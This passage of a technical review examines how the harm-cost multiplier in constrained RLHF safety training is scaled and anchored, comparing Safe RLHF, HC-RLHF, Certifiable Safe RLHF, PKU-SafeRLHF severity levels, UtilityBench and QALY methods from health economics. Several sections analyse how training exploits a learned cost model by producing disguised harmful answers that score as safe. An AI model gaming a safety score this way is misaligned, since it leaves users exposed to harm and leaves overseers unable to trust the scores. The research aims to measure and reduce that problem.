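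The evidence is thin because it comes from only three settings in one model family. Sahoo and colleagues suggest that cautious training makes responses less varied and so easier to exploit, but the variety they measured was almost identical in all three settings, and the derivation in their appendix implies that caution increases variety.

The measure may also have produced the ranking. It divides reward and accuracy by their starting values, plus a tiny number to avoid dividing by zero. For the least cautious version, the gap reached about −3 million, which would happen if none of the first batch of answers was correct and about a third of a later batch was. A gap that far below zero adds nothing to the total, so the least cautious version could have ranked best because of one unlucky batch. A narrow starting model is plausibly easier to exploit, but this experiment doesn't establish that.

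### Retraining the cost model

Collecting new comparisons of the trained model's own responses addresses contamination, which KL penalties and coverage control do not remove. If annotators see the disguised harmful answers that the model learned to produce, the next cost model can learn to score them correctly. Wolf and colleagues' results suggest that the first few rounds of new comparisons would help most, and that developers should keep the old comparisons and restart training from the original language model.

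Retraining also changes the unit of λ, because each new cost model has its own scale. This change of scale can cancel the change in λ that comes from correcting an exploited score. In the three-answer example at β = 0.25, correcting the score of the disguised answer and restarting would raise λ from 0.49 to 1.00 and cut harmful answers from 99% to 50%. If the new cost model also spread its scores twice as widely, λ would be 0.50 instead. λ in the training log would then barely change, even though harmful answers had fallen by about half.

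The new comparisons may also be harder to judge. In Safe RLHF, the model handled most of the safety-related prompts well in later rounds. If annotators then have to choose between two nearly harmless responses, they may disagree more often, and the cost model would give the same difference in harm a smaller gap in scores.

Wolf and colleagues also faced changing scales, so they standardized the scores before comparing each round's proxy with the gold model. This way, two reward models that would rank policies the same way counted as equal. A developer tracking λ over several rounds would need a similar step, such as scoring one fixed set of responses with every cost model.

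### A high-confidence limit

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* deals with a different source of error. Developers can only estimate a model's average cost from a sample of responses, so a model that appears to be within budget may actually exceed it. The paper's method, HC-RLHF, first trains under a stricter limit,

$$\bar{C} + K S \le \tau,$$

where $\bar{C}$ is the average cost in the sample, $S$ its standard deviation, τ the budget, and $K$ a number that grows with the required confidence and shrinks with larger samples. It then scores the trained model's responses to prompts held back from training. If the upper confidence bound on the average cost is within the budget, the method returns the model. Otherwise it reports that it found no solution. At the confidence level in the experiments, the chance of returning a model that exceeds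 the budget is at most 10%, assuming that users' prompts resemble the test prompts and that the sample average follows a normal distribution.

In 30 trials with a small model, HC-RLHF never returned a model that exceeded the budget. In single runs at stricter budgets of −9 and −12, ordinary Safe RLHF exceeded the budget and HC-RLHF did not. These tests all used scores from the cost model used in training, so they would not reveal exploitation of that model. In a more independent comparison on 100 prompts, GPT-4 rated HC-RLHF's response less harmful than Safe RLHF's in 46% of cases and more harmful in 29%.

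Sampling error is usually the smaller problem. With 4,000 test prompts, as in the runs at stricter budgets, and a standard deviation of 5 points, the 90% upper bound is only 0.1 points above the measured average. The error in the three-answer example at β = 0.25 was nearly a full point, and more test prompts would not have reduced it.

The term $KS$ also changes what λ means. Each additional point of cost now affects both the average and the spread, so its weight in the update depends on the response's current cost:

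$$\lambda\Big[1 + K\,\frac{C - \bar{C}}{S}\Big].$$

With the paper's constants and a batch of 64 responses, $K$ would be about 0.7. A cost point would then have a weight of 2.4λ for a response whose cost is two standard deviations above the average and −0.4λ for one two standard deviations below it. The negative weight penalizes lowering the cost of a response that already scores low. This discourages training from pushing the cost of safe answers ever lower to offset harmful ones, but λ is then no longer a single exchange rate between reward and cost.

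HC-RLHF trains its cost model only on comparisons, without the safe/unsafe labels that set the zero point in Safe RLHF. Its zero point is therefore arbitrary, so a guarantee with 90% confidence that the average cost is below zero does not provide the same confidence that the model's responses are safe.

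## Tying the harm score to something outside the model

When a cost model learns harm from human comparisons, λ is expressed in points that have no meaning outside the model. Anchoring ties the score's unit and zero point to something people can observe without the model, such as the share of responses that reviewers judge harmful. Anchors differ in how much of the scale they fix, and in whether the score still matches the anchor once training exploits the score.

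### Counting harmful responses

The simplest anchor is a cost of 1 for each harmful response and 0 for each harmless one. The average cost is then the rate of harmful responses, so a budget of 0.05 allows 5% of responses to be harmful. λ is the reward, net of the KL penalty, given up per harmful response avoided, and λ/100 is the reward given up per percentage point cut from the harm rate. Girgis and colleagues used yes/no costs so they could state every limit as a target rate, but after their separate normalization λ is no longer in these units.

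In the two-answer example, the full answer is harmful and earns 2 points more reward than the cautious one. With a budget of 5% and β = 0.1, λ is 2 + 0.1 × log(0.95/0.05), or 2.29. Avoiding one harmful answer gives up 2 points of reward and adds 0.29 points of KL penalty.

Yes/no costs also limit how much safe answers can offset harmful ones. No answer can score below 0, so making a safe answer even safer doesn't allow more harm elsewhere. Adding harmless prompts still lowers the overall harm rate, however.

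The drawback is that all harms count equally. Suppose half the prompts ask for insults and half for instructions to build a weapon. Complying earns 1 point of reward for insults and 3 for weapon instructions. With a budget of 5%, β = 0.25 and a starting model that complies half the time, the trained model complies with 0.004% of the insult requests and 10% of the weapon requests. Training reduces the harms that earn the least reward the most, so more of the weapon instructions remain even though they are the graver harm.

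A program can check whether an agent stepped on lava, but someone has to judge whether a text is harmful. People can't label every response during training, so a classifier usually stands in for them, and λ becomes the price of avoiding a flagged response. For a yes/no cost, the earlier formula for the price of true harm simplifies to

$$\text{price of true harm} = \frac{\lambda}{h_{\text{flagged}} - h_{\text{passed}}},$$

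where $h_{\text{flagged}}$ and $h_{\text{passed}}$ are the shares of flagged and passed responses that are really harmful, assuming these shares are similar across prompts.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* reports results on 1,000 test responses for a classifier trained on Safe RLHF's data. Of the 548 responses the classifier flagged, 526 were unsafe, as were 8 of the 452 it passed. The two unsafe shares differ by 0.94, so the price of true harm would be only 6% above λ. In the three-answer example at β = 0.25, λ is 0.97 on the 0–1 scale. Every flagged answer is harmful, but 98.4% of those that pass are too, so the formula gives the price of 59 found earlier. A yes/no cost is therefore as open to exploitation as any other learned score, but it is easier to correct because reviewers can estimate both shares by labeling samples of the trained model's flagged and passed responses.

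### A probability and a fixed penalty

The cost in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* is a classifier's probability that a response is unsafe. The classifier is a 7-billion-parameter chat model, fine-tuned on 2,500 labeled prompt-response pairs. A response counts as unsafe if it could help someone do harm, whatever the user seems to intend.

If the classifier is well calibrated, meaning that 30% of the responses it scores 0.3 are unsafe, the average cost is again the expected rate of harmful responses. But a classifier can sort responses correctly without being calibrated. This one gives 0.35 to the refusal about government databases that Safe RLHF's cost model scored 0.70. That is below the 0.5 cutoff, so the refusal is classified as safe, but a hundred such refusals would count as 35 harmful responses.

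The method also replaces the adjusted multiplier with a fixed one. Leaving out the KL penalty, and writing $r(\pi)$ for a policy's average reward, training maximizes

$$r(\pi) - \lambda\,\max\{c(\pi) - b,\; 0\}.$$

A policy within the budget incurs no penalty, and one above it incurs a penalty of λ for each unit of excess. The first section showed that loosening the budget by δ gains at most $\lambda^*\delta$, where $\lambda^*$ is the optimal multiplier. Exceeding the budget by δ incurs a penalty of λδ, so any fixed λ above $\lambda^*$ keeps the best policy within the budget. The fixed λ is therefore only an upper bound on the price of harm, $\lambda^*$. If a λ of 30 keeps the best policy within the budget, the price could be 29 or 0.5.

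The paper's theorem gives a way to choose $\lambda$ without knowing $\lambda^*$. Suppose all rewards lie between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$. The theorem states that if $\lambda \ge R_{\max}/\varepsilon$, the best policy for the penalized objective exceeds the budget by at most $\varepsilon$ and earns at least as much reward as the best policy within the budget. The proof is by contradiction. A policy that exceeded the budget by more than $\varepsilon$ would incur a penalty of more than $R_{\max}$, so its total would be below zero. The best policy within the budget incurs no penalty, and the proof assumes its total is at least zero, which would make it the better policy.

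That last step can fail because rewards learned from comparisons have no fixed zero point, so the best safe policy may have a negative average reward. Suppose a harmful answer has reward 1 and cost 1, a refusal has reward −1 and cost 0, and the budget is 0. By the theorem, λ = 1.25 should keep the average cost at or below 0.8. But the harmful answer's total is 1 − 1.25 = −0.25 and the refusal's is −1, so the best policy always gives the harmful answer, at an average cost of 1. The theorem holds if it uses the full range of rewards, which means requiring $\lambda \ge 2R_{\max}/\varepsilon$.

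Both forms of the bound are in reward points. If rewards run from −10 to 10, the repaired bound requires a λ of 2,000 to limit the excess to one percentage point, and doubling the reward scale doubles the required λ.

The researchers chose a moderate λ by trial and error. When λ varied between 3 and 10, many responses to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around safety training) stayed above the cutoff. A fixed λ of 30 brought every response below it but made many of them much less helpful. In theory, raising λ above $\lambda^*$ changes nothing, so training must have penalized something besides a real excess in the average. Noise is a possible cause, since a small batch's average can exceed the budget by chance and trigger the full penalty.

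Human judges compared the resulting model with three others on 1,172 prompts. P-SACPO is a variant of SACPO.

| Compared with | Helpfulness: won / lost / tied | Harmlessness: won / lost / tied |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 602 / 503 / 67 | 677 / 455 / 40 |
| SACPO | 695 / 461 / 16 | 554 / 509 / 109 |
| P-SACPO | 432 / 258 / 482 | 127 / 97 / 948 |

The model beat Safe RLHF 59% of the time on harmlessness and 54% on helpfulness, with ties counted as half a win. The abstract's figure of about 60% for both is too high for helpfulness. The model's lead over SACPO on harmlessness is small enough to be due to chance.

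The researchers also changed the cost model and the training objective one at a time. This table gives the share of responses that people judged safe.

| | Safe RLHF's cost model | New classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted multiplier | 64.0% | 75.3% |
| Fixed penalty | 70.3% | 93.6% |

Separately, the two changes add 6 and 11 percentage points, but together they add 30. The table can't cleanly separate the two effects because the cost models use different scales, so a given λ or budget means something different in each column. The prompts also came from the paper's own dataset, which supplied the classifier's training examples.

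The new classifier's advantage can be real even though it seems to conflict with an earlier finding. Dai and colleagues got weaker results when they used the logits (raw outputs before conversion to probabilities) of a plain safety classifier as the cost. The new classifier, however, started from a model with safety training and learned from labels designed to separate alarming words from harmful content. Also, GPT-4 judged the earlier test, while people judged the later one.

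The earlier result still points to a weakness of this anchor, because labels alone don't rank unsafe responses. Converting scores to probabilities adds to the problem by shrinking the differences between very harmful responses. Lowering a raw score from 6 to 4 reduces the probability of being unsafe by only 1.6 percentage points, while lowering it from 1 to −1 reduces it by 46. Training therefore gives little reward for the first improvements to a very harmful response. The same flattening helps with very safe responses. Lowering a score from −5 to −10 frees only 0.7 percentage points of budget, so very safe responses can no longer offset many harmful ones.

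The human reviews show no clear sign that training exploited the classifier. The classifier passed 898 responses from the model trained against it, and reviewers judged 56 of them (6.2%) unsafe. For Safe RLHF, which was trained against a different cost model, they judged 9.2% of the passed responses unsafe. Heavy exploitation should have made the first share higher than the second, but the first could also be lower because that model gives fewer harmful responses overall.

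### Levels of severity

Ji, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, address the problem of counting all harms equally. Their dataset has 265,000 pairs of prompts and responses, and people working with AI assigned each unsafe pair to one of three levels:

| Level | Typical effect | Response needed | Share of unsafe pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight discomfort, no law broken | Simple personal measures | 13.5% |
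| Moderate | Noticeable damage to individuals, up to death | Government or professional help | 72.5% |
| Severe | Mass casualties or comparable damage to groups | National or international resources | 14% |

The levels only give an order, so averaging them requires assigning a number to each. The choice of numbers largely determines what training focuses on, as the dataset's mix of levels shows.

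| Weights for minor / moderate / severe | Minor share of total harm | Moderate share | Severe share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 2 / 3 | 7% | 72% | 21% |
| 1 / 10 / 100 | 1% | 34% | 65% |
| 1 / 100 / 10,000 | 0.01% | 5% | 95% |

Halving the number of moderately harmful responses would cut total harm by 36% with the first set of weights and by 2% with the last. With weights of 1, 2 and 3, three responses containing foul language count as much as one that helps cause mass casualties. Few people would defend that ratio, but they can see it and object to it, whereas nobody has stated the ratios inside a raw cost score, which matter just as much.

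The middle level also covers a very wide range of harms, including a business being sued for using unlicensed software and a fatal injury. Giving the level any single weight means counting these two as equally harmful.

Developers can avoid choosing weights by setting a separate budget for each level, such as 5% for minor harm and 0.01% for severe harm. Each multiplier is then in reward points per response of that level, and their ratio shows how much more reward the model gives up to avoid a severe response than a minor one. The difficulty is measuring such a low rate. To be 95% confident that severe responses make up less than 0.01%, reviewers would have to read about 30,000 responses and find none. (Strict dominance needs no weights either, but it doesn't yield a single price.)

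A classifier could read the responses instead, but severity is hard to classify. Ji and colleagues trained a classifier that was 93% accurate at telling safe from unsafe, but it recognized only 64% of the severe cases and 47% of the minor ones. It also wrongly called 2.65% of non-severe pairs severe. With weights of 1, 10 and 100, those false alarms would add as much as 2.65 points to the average cost per response, while truly severe responses should add only 0.1 if they made up 0.1% of the total. The false-alarm rate may be lower on ordinary conversations than on this dataset, but it would have to be far lower before the average reflected severe harm. Training could also exploit the roughly one-third of severe cases that the classifier misses.

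Comparisons carry some information about severity. Ji and colleagues asked people to grade the safety of responses, some of them from models outside the training data, and found that the cost model's score fell steadily as the grade improved. A score of zero matched the boundary between unsafe and safe grades. This supports the zero point that safety labels provide, but it doesn't establish the correct spacing between scores, because the grades, like comparisons, only rank responses.

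### A stated reference point

Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, turn comparisons into costs with an openly stated unit. Their benchmark measures the consequences of wrong answers, not harmful content. It has 15,000 questions, half of which a model should decline because they lack information or rest on a false premise. Several language models acted as judges. Shown four questions at a time, they picked the ones where a wrong answer would do the most and the least damage. A Bradley-Terry model turned these picks into a score $\eta_i$ for each question, and the cost of a wrong answer is

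$$L_i = 2\exp\big(\eta_i - \text{median}(\eta)\big).$$

The median question has a cost of 2, while a correct answer earns 1. Costs range from 0.07 to 104.7, with a mean of 5.12. Lei and colleagues call the unit an explicit modeling choice and base it on experiments with money in which people weighed losses about twice as heavily as equal gains. Those experiments are thin support for comparing a right answer with a wrong one, but they give readers something definite to dispute.

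Using the exponential is a second modeling choice. Under the Bradley-Terry model, $\exp(\eta_i-\eta_j)$ is the odds that judges find question $i$ more consequential than question $j$. The formula treats these odds as the ratio of the damage, so if judges pick question $i$ over question $j$ three times out of four, question $i$ is assigned three times the damage. As with the harm score, this treats agreement among judges as a measure of how large the harm is. Halving every $\eta$ before taking the exponential would preserve the order and the median but narrow the range to between 0.38 and 14.5. Doubling every $\eta$ would widen it to between 0.003 and about 5,500.

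The unit determines when a model should answer. Let $p$ be the chance that its answer is right and $C_R$ the cost of declining a question it could have answered. Answering is worthwhile when $p - (1-p)L \ge -C_R$, which gives

$$p \ge \frac{L - C_R}{1 + L}.$$

Lei and colleagues set $C_R$ to 2. Keeping that value and changing only the cost of the median question gives these thresholds:

| Cost set for the median question | Median question | Question with the mean cost | Costliest question |
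|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | always answer | 16% | 94% |
| 2 (the benchmark's choice) | always answer | 51% | 97% |
| 10 | 73% | 89% | 99% |

Under the benchmark's own settings, a wrong answer to the median question is penalized exactly as much as declining it, so a model would lose nothing by answering even if it were sure to be wrong. If the median were set at 10, the model would need 73% confidence to answer the same question, even though the judges' picks would be unchanged.

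Lei and colleagues derive the refusal cost $C_R$ as a shadow price: the multiplier on a limited budget for handling requests that a model declined unnecessarily. Its unit is correct answers per unnecessary refusal, which is far easier to interpret than reward points per cost point. When they varied $C_R$ from 0 to 64, the ranking of 20 models barely changed between 0.5 and 4 but changed substantially from 16 upward.

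To check the judges, 25 graduate students compared 1,500 of the questions. Their ranking correlated at 0.71 with the models' ranking. This supports the order of the costs, but a rank correlation doesn't show whether the ratios between the costs or their unit are right.

This design limits exploitation because each question has a fixed cost, which a model can't lower by rewording its answer. Constrained training could do the same by assigning each dangerous request a severity in advance and multiplying it by a yes/no judgment of whether the response is harmful. Training could then exploit only the yes/no judgment. However, two harmful answers to the same request would count equally, even if one gave much more dangerous detail.

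### How health economists anchor choices

Health economists have faced the same problem for longer. They measure the benefit of treatments in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where a year in full health counts as 1 and being dead counts as 0. To value the health states in between, they often ask people which of two states they would prefer. *Prognostic Information on Progression to Dementia* explains that the answers give only the relative distances between states, so researchers need further information to place the states on the scale from dead to full health.

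Time trade-off is one source of that information. A person who finds ten years in some state as good as six years in full health values the state at 0.6. These interviews are demanding. *Dealing with the health state 'dead' when using discrete choice experiments* describes how a widely used questionnaire grew from 243 possible states to 3,125, which made the interviews much more costly and encouraged the move to simple choices.

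In *Transforming discrete choice experiment latent scale values for EQ-5D-3L*, Webb, O'Dwyer and colleagues (2020) analyzed the choices of 1,450 members of the UK public. They needed only three extra questions, which asked people to rate three health states, including being dead, on a visual scale.

Suppose the choices put a middle state one third of the way from full health to the worst state, and people rate full health 95, the worst state 10 and being dead 20 on a scale from 0 to 100. Setting being dead to 0 and full health to 1 gives the worst state a value of (10 − 20)/(95 − 20) = −0.13, below the 0 for being dead. The middle state lies a third of the way down from 1 to −0.13, at 0.62.

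Suppose a treatment costs £20,000 and gives a patient ten years in full health instead of in the middle state. The rows below use the same choices and differ only in the anchor.

| Anchor | Worst state | Middle state | QALYs gained | Cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings, with dead at 5 | 0.06 | 0.69 | 3.1 | £6,350 |
| Ratings, with dead at 20 | −0.13 | 0.62 | 3.8 | £5,290 |
| Time trade-off, worst state at −0.5 | −0.50 | 0.50 | 5.0 | £4,000 |

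Cost per QALY corresponds to λ here, and the anchor alone changes it by more than half. Real studies show differences too. In an earlier test reported in the *Proceedings of Patient Reported Outcome Measures (PROMs) Conference Birmingham 2018*, Webb and colleagues obtained values typically higher than the standard UK values, which come from time trade-off. The respondents and the type of question also differed, so the anchor may not explain the whole gap.

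The field has no single agreed anchor. *An exploration of methods for obtaining 0 = dead anchors* (Shah, Ramos-Goñi and colleagues, 2020) compared four methods for a children's questionnaire. One adds a length of life to each option, so that people trade years against health and zero years corresponds to being dead. The Dutch study *Estimating a Preference-Based Value Set for the Mental Health Quality of Life Questionnaire* used this method, and the Australian protocol *A new health economic measure for improving the health and wellbeing of older Australians* describes a plan to do the same.

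Including death among the options can also cause errors. Flynn, Louviere and colleagues (2008) warn in *Rescaling quality of life values from discrete choice experiments for use as QALYs* that some people's choices between living and dying violate the statistical model's assumptions, which probably puts the zero in the wrong place. For example, if someone prefers every living state to death, the model can't estimate a finite distance between those states and death, just as a cost model can't estimate a finite gap when annotators are unanimous.

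A similar method for harm would ask annotators a trade-off question, such as how many responses with a mild swear word would be as bad as one with a potentially fatal dosage error. Their answers would measure how bad they think each harm is, independently of how easily they notice it. In the earlier example, the cost scale weighted the swear word about seven times as heavily as the dosage error. If annotators equated one dosage error with 200 swear words, the scale would be wrong by a factor of about 1,400.

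Rescaling the scores couldn't repair that error. Two anchors set a zero point and a unit, but the distances between scores keep their proportions, so the swear word would still count seven times as much. Developers need more reference responses to test the spacing, and if the spacing is wrong, they need a curved conversion or a new cost model.

The analogy fails for exploitation because a language model in training shifts towards responses whose harm the cost model underrates, while illnesses don't change in response to the questionnaire. Anchors set on reference responses before training don't reveal this shift.

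### Measured exchange rates

A developer can also leave the scores unanchored and measure the trade-off on finished models, by training two models that differ only in their budget and having people judge the harm and helpfulness of their responses. Suppose reviewers find 8% of one model's responses harmful and 3% of the stricter model's, and judges prefer the stricter model's answers to harmless requests 46% of the time. The stricter model then loses 4 percentage points of win rate, compared with an even split, and produces 5 percentage points fewer harmful responses, an exchange rate of 0.8 points of win rate per point of harm removed.

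Estimating this rate precisely takes large samples. With 1,000 comparisons and 1,000 labeled responses per model, the 95% interval runs from about 0.1 to 1.5. With ten times as many, it runs from about 0.6 to 1.0. The rate is also an average over the whole drop from 8% to 3%, and it may be much higher for the last percentage point than for the first.

The two models must differ only in the weight on harm. Safe RLHF's three rounds made Alpaca-7B both less harmful and more helpful, but each round also brought new data and more training, so dividing one change by the other gives a negative price. Dai and colleagues' comparison of seven fixed weights suits this purpose better because only the weight varied, but GPT-4 judged the responses. If people labeled those models' responses, the results would give real exchange rates between helpfulness and harm.

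The choice of judge also affects whether we can measure an exchange rate between helpfulness and harm. When Chittepu and colleagues varied λ in best-of-N selection with Llama, the Beaver models' scores would have given a clear rate, but GPT-4o-mini's ratings changed too little to calculate a meaningful one.

The reward also needs to be tied to something outside the model. Even when harm is expressed as a rate, λ is still measured in reward points, and those points depend on how consistently annotators agreed about helpfulness. A win rate is easier to understand, but it also depends on how much judges agree. If a stricter model leaves out a crucial warning and most judges don't notice, its win rate barely falls. Where tasks allow it, a developer could avoid this by counting outcomes, and report how many more harmless requests the model refuses, or how many fewer problems it solves, for each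 harmful response avoided.

Measured rates withstand exploitation better than the other anchors because reviewers see the responses that training produced, though reviewers can still miss well-disguised harm. The ratio of reward lost to harmful answers avoided can also look normal when nearly all answers are harmful. In the three-answer example at β = 0.25, tightening the budget from 0 to −0.2 loses 2 points of reward for each harmful answer avoided, the same as with an accurate cost model. But harmful answers fall only from 99.2% to 99.0%, whereas an accurate cost model would have cut them from 50% to 40%. Readers would notice the problem only if the developer published the rates as well as the ratio.

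A developer who reports a λ should publish these beside it:

- the reward and cost models, or their scores on a public set of responses, together with the starting model, the training prompts and β
- the budget, the average cost at the end of training, and a plot of λ showing whether it had settled or reached a cap
- any division or normalization between the λ in the log and the update to the model
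- what a cost of zero and a cost of one stand for, and the weight given to each level of severity
- the share of responses that people judge harmful before and after training, with separate figures for those the cost model flags and those it passes
- the helpfulness lost between two budgets, in a unit such as unnecessary refusals, with the harmful share at each budget and the margin of error
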